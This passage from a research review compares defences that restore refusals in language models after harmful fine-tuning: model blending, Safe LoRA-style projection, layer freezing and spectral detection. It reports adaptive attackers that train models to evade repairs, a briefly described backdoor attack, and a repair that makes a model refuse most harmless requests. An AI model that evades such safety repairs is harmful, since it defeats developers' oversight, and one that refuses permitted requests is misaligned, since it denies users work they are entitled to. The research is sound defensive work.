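In the experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, raising τ to 1, which turns SafeMERGE into a whole-model blend, made models safer but less accurate. Each added matrix also receives the full safe share, so this is not the matched control. For Llama-2, the average safe share is 0.0875 in the selective version and 0.2 at τ = 1, about 2.3 times as large. That increase could account for all of the lost accuracy.

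The RESTA-Instruct baseline blends the whole fine-tuned model with the aligned one. On GSM8K and PubMedQA, it kept between 50% and 93% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning, depending on the model, while SafeMERGE kept at least 91%. Its largest drops in accuracy on these two tasks were from 77.0% to 65.7% for Qwen-2.5 on GSM8K and from 72.6% to 64.5% for Llama-2 on PubMedQA. On one collection of telecom questions, it kept only about 35% of Llama-2's gain, while SafeMERGE kept 98%.

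The two repairs differ in more than layer selection, which may explain part of selection's apparently clear win. Djuhera and colleagues settled on a weight of 0.5 for the aligned model. If this means an even interpolation, the blend removed half of every update, whereas SafeMERGE removed about 9% of the update in Llama-2. The blend's donor also had no extra refusal training. A whole-model blend that used the safe donor with a share of 0.0875 would be a much closer match to SafeMERGE.

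Farn and colleagues got better results from blending with the aligned model when they chose the mixing weight on validation data. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of data: worked reasoning, doctor-patient conversations, code, and calls to software tools. They averaged each result over three training runs with different random seeds, which few studies of selective repair do.

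Blending often brought the share of harmful answers close to the aligned model's while maintaining or improving task performance. Safety and task performance changed smoothly with the mixing weight, so a developer could choose a compromise between them. Fine-tuning Llama-3 on reasoning and medical data had reduced its ability to follow instructions about form, and blending restored most of that ability. Blending also reduced harmful answers in Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion.

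The baselines were dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, and both helped only slightly. The experiments show that a developer can often repair a model without choosing layers or collecting safety data. No baseline was a selective repair, so the experiments leave open whether choosing layers would have improved the result. They also tested only direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks.

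### Projection against shrinking

The most careful control comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested a projection in the style of Safe LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 100 harmful examples and projected the updates with

C = VVᵀ/σ₁²

where σ₁ is V's largest singular value. This C leaves V's strongest output direction unchanged and shrinks all others. In the control, they multiplied each matrix's original update by whatever factor gave it the same norm as its projection.

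The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that the model refused, as a range over three training runs. The original model refused 92% to 96%. The column for the remaining norm covers every attack in the experiment.

| Repair | Norm remaining | Refusals, attention and MLP trained, 5 passes | Refusals, attention trained, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection, τ = 0.5 | 28–79% | 0–4% | 0% |
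| Projection, τ = 0.7 | 17–31% | 52–80% | 6–12% |
| Projection of every matrix (τ = 1) | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% |
| Shrinking to the same norm as at τ = 1 | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% |
| Projection of every matrix onto a random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% |

Projection restored more refusals than shrinking the update did after both kinds of fine-tuning, so its benefit does not come only from making the update smaller. But shrinking worked just as well against attackers who adapted their training to evade a weight repair. The random subspace is a weaker control because it left several times as much of the update in place.

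This is better evidence for the alignment difference V than Ponkshe and colleagues found. In their tests, the part of a harmful update along the strongest half of V's directions was more harmful than the part along a random half. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights and kept half of the directions, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA and kept little outside V's few strongest directions. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

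These results don't support projecting only selected matrices. Projecting all of them restored the most refusals, and thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 restored fewer because they left some harmful updates in place. But sparing a matrix only helps if its update contains something worth keeping, and these fine-tunes taught only harmful answers. A fairer test would repeat the experiment with a useful task in the training data.

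Lee and colleagues also tried splitting each matrix's update into singular directions and removing the two strongest, which requires neither V nor a choice of layers. Across 12 harmful fine-tunes of three models, with updates only to the attention matrices, this raised the average AdvBench refusal rate from 1.0% to 94.0%, close to the original 95.5%. On HarmBench, the rate reached 81.3%, compared with 88.2% originally.

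This repair was less reliable after longer or broader training. When all seven kinds of matrix in Llama-3.1-8B were adapted over eight training passes, removing two directions restored only 35% of the original refusal rate. Testing only on short attention fine-tunes would have greatly overestimated the repair. The same could be true of selective repairs, which researchers often test only on query and value updates.

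### A shared test of several repairs

Seth and colleagues used SafeTune to run several repairs on the same fine-tuned models, with the same prompts and judges. Their simplest weight patch, task arithmetic, takes the weight change from extra training on human preferences for helpful and harmless answers and adds it to the whole fine-tuned model.

They compared it with two approaches that require training. Constrained fine-tuning repeats the task training with a safeguard built in, and unlearning trains the finished model against harmful answers. The table gives the mean refusal rate over seven sets of harmful prompts:

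| Model and fine-tuning data | Aligned | Fine-tuned | Task arithmetic | Constrained fine-tuning | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic raised the refusal rate by 19 to 21 points in all three Llama-3.1 models. The final rate was 96.7% after mild drift and 71.1% in a severe case, mostly because the starting rates differed. Seth and colleagues read these results as a sign that patches work well after mild drift, while approaches that require training do better after moderate or severe drift. But the similar gains suggest that the patch adds a roughly fixed amount of refusal instead of undoing what fine-tuning did. That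 would also explain why the mathematics model ended 16 points above the aligned model, which had never lost refusals to fine-tuning.

The results give little evidence that choosing layers matters. Seth and colleagues present task arithmetic as the best weight patch in all four settings. Their library includes SafeMERGE, and if they ran it in those settings, it did no better. Across eight combinations of model and data, the three best patches had mean refusal rates within 0.3 percentage points of one another, but the paper doesn't name those three or give SafeMERGE's average. Seth and colleagues also decline to rank patches this close together, because every figure comes from a single run.

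They do report SafeMERGE's results for a Llama-3.2-3B model fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They calibrated each repair separately, and measured accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions:

| Version | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
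| Task arithmetic at 0.2 strength | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA at 0.3 strength | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE, τ = 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

SafeMERGE has the best overall result, but its advantage over task arithmetic is small, and the two tie on HarmBench. Every refusal rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 prompts per set. If so, the gap on AdvBench is 11 prompts.

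A threshold τ of 0.70 selected 44% of Llama-2's matrices in the original experiments, so a τ of 0.95 could select nearly all of them. The best repair in this comparison may therefore have been close to a whole-model blend. Reporting how many matrices it changed would show whether it was.

The strength of the safety update mattered far more than the choice between these methods. In a separate run, using task arithmetic to add the update at full strength lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

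### Costs that a refusal average misses

Seth and colleagues measure over-refusal separately from the seven-set average, using 1,320 harmless requests that sound alarming, but they do not give those rates beside the averages for the repairs. Without those rates, one can't tell whether the 99.1% after unlearning comes from a model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or one that refuses anything suspicious.

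A repair can make a model refuse harmless requests. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues repaired a Qwen model by writing the refusal direction back into its hidden states. The repaired model refused 98% of harmful requests, close to the original's 99%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones, while the original had refused none. Removing the two strongest directions from an update did not have this side effect in the 12 fine-tunes described above. Over-refusal averaged 0.8%, compared with 3.5% for the original models.

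Task accuracy can also collapse unnoticed. SCRUB, one of the patches that Seth and colleagues tested, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school mathematics to zero. The measured loss can also depend on the metric. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples, then removed just enough of each update to restore refusals. The model kept 98% of what it had learned when measured by the probability it gave to reference answers, but 28% when measured by the overlap between those answers and its own.

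General safety tests can also miss the harm that matters most in a particular use. The model that Seth and colleagues trained on 1,035 loan decisions shows how a repair can look complete when it isn't. The table includes requests that invited unlawful discrimination, and the share of answers that cited a protected characteristic such as sex or religion:

| Version | General harmful requests refused | Discriminatory requests refused | Answers citing protected characteristics | Quality of loan decisions |
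|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| Fine-tuned | 87.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| Repaired | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| Repaired and steered | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The repaired model refused more general harmful requests than the original, so it would look fully restored on a general refusal test. But it cited protected characteristics more often than the original. The percentages in the two discrimination columns are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that the test had only 24 prompts. If so, fine-tuning raised the number of answers citing protected characteristics from 16 to 23, and the repair lowered it only to 22. The loan decisions improved at the same time, so the problem would not have shown up in a test of task quality either.

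Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state while the model writes, helped somewhat more. Seth and colleagues had first looked for the layers behind the problem and identified mainly later ones. Strong steering there severely damaged the model's usefulness, while gentler steering in early layers produced the last row of the table. Because they changed the strength and the layers together, the improvement may have come from the lower strength. Still, their diagnosis did not lead them to the layers where steering worked.

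## What happens when the located layers are protected

All of these repairs begin after fine-tuning has damaged the model. A company that runs fine-tuning for its customers can act earlier, because it controls which weights the training may change. If refusal sits in certain layers, freezing those layers should preserve it while the rest of the model learns the customer's task. Li, Su and colleagues call this a central motivation for locating safety regions.

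Freezing the layers where refusal was located may not preserve refusal. It fixes the function each layer computes, but training can still change the layer's input and how later layers use its output. If layers 6 to 12 of a 32-layer model are frozen, the other 25 can still be trained. Changes in the six layers below may alter the hidden state of a harmful request so much that the frozen layers no longer react to it. Changes in the 19 layers above may cause the model to answer the request regardless of the frozen layers' output.

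### Early results for and against freezing

Li, Yao and colleagues used the safety layers they located in a defence called Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT), which freezes those layers and trains the rest. They report that it significantly preserves safety, maintains task performance and needs less computation than training the whole model. According to Baek's slides, they tested it on ordinary data, openly harmful data and two less direct attacks, one of which plants a backdoor (a trigger that makes the model misbehave). Harmful answers were much rarer than after full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues, however, say the original tests covered only backdoor and ordinary instruction data. The discrepancy matters because Lee and colleagues found in their own tests that freezing fails on openly harmful data.

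Wei and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that cheap fine-tuning attacks still worked when they limited how much the weights their pruning scores had marked as critical for safety could change. But those weights make up only about 3% of the model, so a defender could reasonably hope that freezing half the network would work better.

Research on factual knowledge gives another reason for doubt. Causal tracing locates a fact by restoring a model's hidden states one layer at a time and checking where the correct answer returns. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that editing a fact works best at a different layer from the one this method identifies. Lee and colleagues cite that result and ask whether a defender can protect refusal at the place where a researcher can recover it.

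### Supplying clean hidden states to a damaged model

The experiments used six aligned models from four pretrained families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu-3-8B (built on the same pretrained Llama), OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They excluded Mistral-7B because it refused only 16 to 18% of AdvBench requests before any attack.

The researchers find the transition depth by replacing the damaged model's hidden state after one layer with the original's, first for the whole prompt and then for each new token. The patched model generates each token and both models receive it, so they always process the same text.

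In Llama-3.1-8B after 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly. Patching after layer 12 gave a refusal rate of 0 to 5%, patching after layer 15 gave 77 to 91%, and patching after layer 18 gave 90 to 93%, close to the original 92 to 96%. The transition depth was 15 in all three runs, and changing the threshold from half of the recoverable refusal to a quarter or three quarters did not move it. The figure of 17 given earlier is the average of a separate set of runs.

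Inserting any foreign state might disrupt a harmful answer, so a control experiment used clean states from other prompts. At layer 18, a state from a harmless prompt produced 0 to 7% refusals, a state from a different harmful prompt 47 to 55%, and the state from the same prompt 90 to 95%. At layer 27, a state from a different harmful prompt worked about as well as the one from the same prompt. This suggests that by layer 27 the state mostly carries the decision to refuse and little information specific to the request.

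Lee and colleagues found no consistent relation between the transition depth and where the aligned model writes its refusal direction. The last layer that writes it was above the transition depth in two models and below it in two others.

### Freezing everything up to the transition depth

If a clean state at layer 17 is enough for refusal, protecting layers 0 to 17 looks like the obvious defence. Lee and colleagues repeated the attack with those 18 layers frozen, and did the same in the other five models at their own depths. As a control, they froze equally many layers at the other end of the network. The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench, and the share of answers that a second judge, Llama-Guard, rated unsafe, as ranges over three training runs with 100 harmful examples each:

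| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals, aligned model | Refusals, frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, frozen | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 to 17 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0 to 15 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0 to 16 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0 to 20 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
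| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 to 31 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0 to 39 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Refusal almost disappeared in every model. The result for Llama was the same when the researchers trained all the weights in the unprotected layers instead of using LoRA.

Freezing the located layers lowered the unsafe rate in all six models, while the control had little effect except in Qwen, where the two ranges overlap. The unsafe rates look better than the refusal counts because many answers from the frozen models contained no stock refusal but gave no harmful help either. Such answers made up 30% of the total, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen, and two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. One Llama model, asked for a program to steal company data, repeated the request and added that it "is highly illegal and unethical". The refusal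 count therefore understates what freezing preserved, most of all in OLMo-2-13B. Even so, unsafe rates of 23 to 92% are far too high for a model to be released.

Freezing the published safety layers did no better. Lee and colleagues ran SPPFT on the four models for which the original paper reports safety layers, using the same bands. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal fell from above 92% to between 0 and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band higher up, as a control, worked about as well. The published bands did best on gemma-2b-it, where refusal was 12 to 19% against 4 to 15% for the control, but the control still had higher refusal in one of the three runs.

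Another experiment suggests why protecting a band of middle layers has trouble preserving refusal. When the researchers trained only the first four layers, refusal fell to between 0 and 32% in all six of their main models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Every published band starts at layer 6 or later, so protecting it still allows those four layers to change.

### Where the damage goes

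To see how the attack succeeded without the frozen layers, Lee and colleagues measured the transition depth again in Llama models that they had trained with different numbers of layers frozen:

| Frozen layers | Transition depth over three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 15 to 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 27 to 28 |
| 0 to 23 | 29 to 30 |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or deeper |

Some of this shift is unavoidable. The original and attacked models are identical up to the frozen boundary, so patching there changes nothing and the transition must lie higher. But the method does not require it to be ten layers higher. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, supplying a clean state after layer 24 still recovered almost no refusals, so the changes in the last seven layers were enough to override that state. The unrestricted attack also changed those seven layers, yet supplying a clean state from layer 15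 still led to a refusal.

The restricted training also changed each open matrix more. As the researchers froze more layers, the whole update's norm shrank to 55% of its unrestricted value, while the average norm per open matrix grew to 157%. Consistent with this, a test in the opposite direction found that putting the restricted model's hidden state into the original Llama at layer 28 cut refusal from over 90% to zero. A state from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 78 to 85%.

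Only Llama showed the long jump. In Tulu, which has the same architecture and pretrained weights, the transition moved only from layer 15 to layer 17, two above the frozen boundary. It was two or three layers above the boundary in the OLMo models, four above in Yi and four to nine above in Qwen. Freezing forces the transition to move at least one layer, so the shorter shifts are weak evidence that damage moves to a distant part of the network. They do show that the attack can succeed using only layers above the boundary.

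The OLMo models are a partial exception when nearly every layer is frozen. With only the last layer trainable, refusal fell to 11% or less in Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, but stayed at 66 to 73% in OLMo-2-7B and 90 to 96% in OLMo-2-13B, which gave no unsafe answers. Making one more layer trainable lowered the OLMo rates to 33 to 50% and 71 to 78%. As measured by Llama-Guard, freezing all but the last layer also worked in Qwen, which rarely refused in recognisable phrases but gave unsafe answers to at most 3% of requests. Freezing this much of the model may leave too little trainable for the customer's task.

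### When freezing helps

With fewer harmful examples, freezing can work well, and it matters which layers the defender freezes. The table gives refusal rates at low doses:

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Equally many frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
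| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama, OLMo-2-7B and Tulu, protecting the located layers clearly works better than the control. This is good evidence that the transition depth reflects a real property of these models, even though the protection doesn't last. In Llama, it held at ten harmful examples but had collapsed by 25.

A company is more likely to receive a mixture of harmful and harmless data. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, 5% of them harmful, and freezing layers 0 to 17 kept refusal at 74 to 92%, versus 0 to 10% without freezing. The model with frozen layers still learned most of the task, as its loss on reference answers fell from 1.94 to about 1.54, compared with about 1.49 without freezing. With the same layers frozen, refusal dropped to between 8 and 14% when 15% of the data was harmful, and to at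 most 4% when 35% was.

They conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data accidentally include a few per cent of harmful examples. That may not hold for large datasets, because every mixture in the experiment had 100 examples, so 5% meant five harmful ones. The same share of 10,000 examples would be 500, five times the number at which freezing failed completely. If the number of harmful examples matters more than their share, as the results from purely harmful data suggest, freezing could still fail on a large and mostly clean dataset. Repeating the 5% mixture with 1,000 examples would test this.

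These experiments also provide little evidence about entirely harmless data, which can weaken refusals too. SPPFT's original tests included ordinary data, and the later results don't contradict its success on that data.

### Removing an update's strongest directions

Lee and colleagues' simplest weight repair removes the two strongest singular directions from each matrix's update, without relying on a particular location in the network. It worked well after short fine-tunes of the attention matrices but less well after longer or broader training. Removing two random directions instead after the short fine-tunes never brought refusal above 26%. Random directions usually hold less of the update's energy, so this control doesn't show that the particular directions matter.

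For Llama trained on all seven kinds of matrix, the table shows the average norm of an update and the share of its energy in the two strongest directions. The norm left after removal follows from these as norm × √(1 − share):

| Passes over the data | Norm of update | Energy in two strongest directions | Norm left | Refusals after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 50% | 0.14 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.32 | 55% | 0.22 | 79% |
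| 3 | 0.47 | 59% | 0.30 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 60% | 0.39 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 61% | 0.44 | 34% |

The two strongest directions held a slightly larger share of the energy after eight passes than after one. But the whole update had grown, so the repair left three times as much of it as after one pass. This remainder was twice the size of the entire one-pass update.

An attacker who trained specifically to evade the repair defeated it completely. Refusal stayed at zero after the two directions were removed, and 94 to 98% of answers were unsafe. The remaining norm was only about 0.21, so its size can't fully explain the result. Projecting every matrix in the style of Safe LoRA recovered 94 to 98% of refusals in the same attacked models, so the attack did not also evade that repair. The researchers did not test an attacker who had prepared for the projection.

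A defender would at least like a warning that the repair is going to fail. Lee and colleagues tried a detector that measures how evenly an update spreads its energy over its singular directions. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the strengths of those directions and R is the rank of the update, the score is

(Σsⱼ²)² / (R·Σsⱼ⁴)

A rank-16 update scores 2/16, or 0.125, if it has only two directions and they are equally strong. It scores 1 if it has 16 equally strong directions. The alarm threshold, 0.546, was set using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, three of which exceeded it.

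The repair failed on 14 of the attacks, meaning that it restored less than 80% of the original refusal rate. The detector flagged only three of these, all from the attacker who had trained to evade the repair. Ten of the 11 it missed were ordinary harmful fine-tunes whose scores looked like those of harmless ones. The table above suggests that this happened because longer training mainly made the updates larger, and the score measures only their shape. Adding the norm of the update to the score might help, but long harmless fine-tunes probably produce large updates too.

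Removing four directions instead of two restored refusal to at least 98% in nine mixtures of harmless and harmful data. But the smallest number of directions that worked ranged from one to four, and neither the detector's statistic nor the energy in the top two directions predicted it.

### Freezing before and restoring after

Restoring layers can succeed where freezing the same layers fails. Supplying the original hidden state after layer 15 at every token has the same effect as restoring layers 0 to 15, because the restored layers would compute exactly that state. The patching experiment therefore implies that, after an unrestricted attack with 100 harmful examples, restoring layers 0 to 15 of Llama would bring refusal back to 77–91%, and restoring layers 0 to 18 would bring it back to 90–93%.

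In the freezing experiment, layers 0 to 17 had their original weights, as they do after restoration, yet the model refused at most 1% of requests. The two cases differ only in the upper layers. If the lower layers are trainable, much of the weakening of refusal can occur there, and restoring those layers later reverses it. Freezing them means that the training loss falls only if the upper layers suppress refusal by themselves. Restoration comes after training has finished, so the upper layers have not been trained to compensate for it unless an attacker planned for it in advance.

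The failure of freezing is therefore evidence only against restoring a fixed list of layers after fine-tuning, not against restoring layers in general. If a developer had trained only layers 18 to 31, for example to save memory, the published safety layers would still hold their original weights, so restoring them would change nothing. Judging by the patching results, the developer might have to restore everything up to layer 27 or 28. A method that compares weights after fine-tuning would at least avoid selecting the unchanged layers, because they have no update to detect.

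Restoring layers 0 to 15 is much less selective than SafeMERGE, since it discards the whole fine-tuning update in half the network. These fine-tunes taught the model only harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a useful skill the restoration would remove.

Training an update into a layer can give a model a behaviour even if freezing that layer would not protect it. Zhang and colleagues trained their recovery adapter on layers 12 and 13 of the same Llama model, which were among the 18 whose freezing failed, and harmful answers stayed near zero even when 90% of the fine-tuning data were harmful. The numbers are not comparable, because the attacks differed in strength and SLDR also routes suspicious requests, but the pattern resembles the one that Hase and colleagues found for facts.

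### Five checks for a defence based on location

From these failures, Lee and colleagues draw five checks that a localisation should pass before anyone builds a defence on it:

1. Tell the attacker how the defence works. Freezing and the removal of two directions both ended at zero refusal against attackers who knew about them.
2. Report the range in which it works. Llama's freeze held at five harmful examples and failed at 100.
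3. Test harmless requests as well. Writing the refusal direction back into Qwen restored almost all refusals, but the model then declined two thirds of harmless requests.
4. Compare it with a matched control. Against the adaptive attackers, shrinking the update worked as well as projecting it.
5. Give the defender something to measure that reveals a failure. The spectral detector missed 11 of 14.

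How much each check matters depends on who fine-tunes the model. A developer who repairs a model after training it on their own harmless data faces no adaptive attacker, and can measure refusals directly on the repaired model instead of relying on a detector. They still need to test which training settings the repair works under, because developers have ordinary reasons to train for more passes and on more kinds of matrix, and both changes weakened the two-direction repair.
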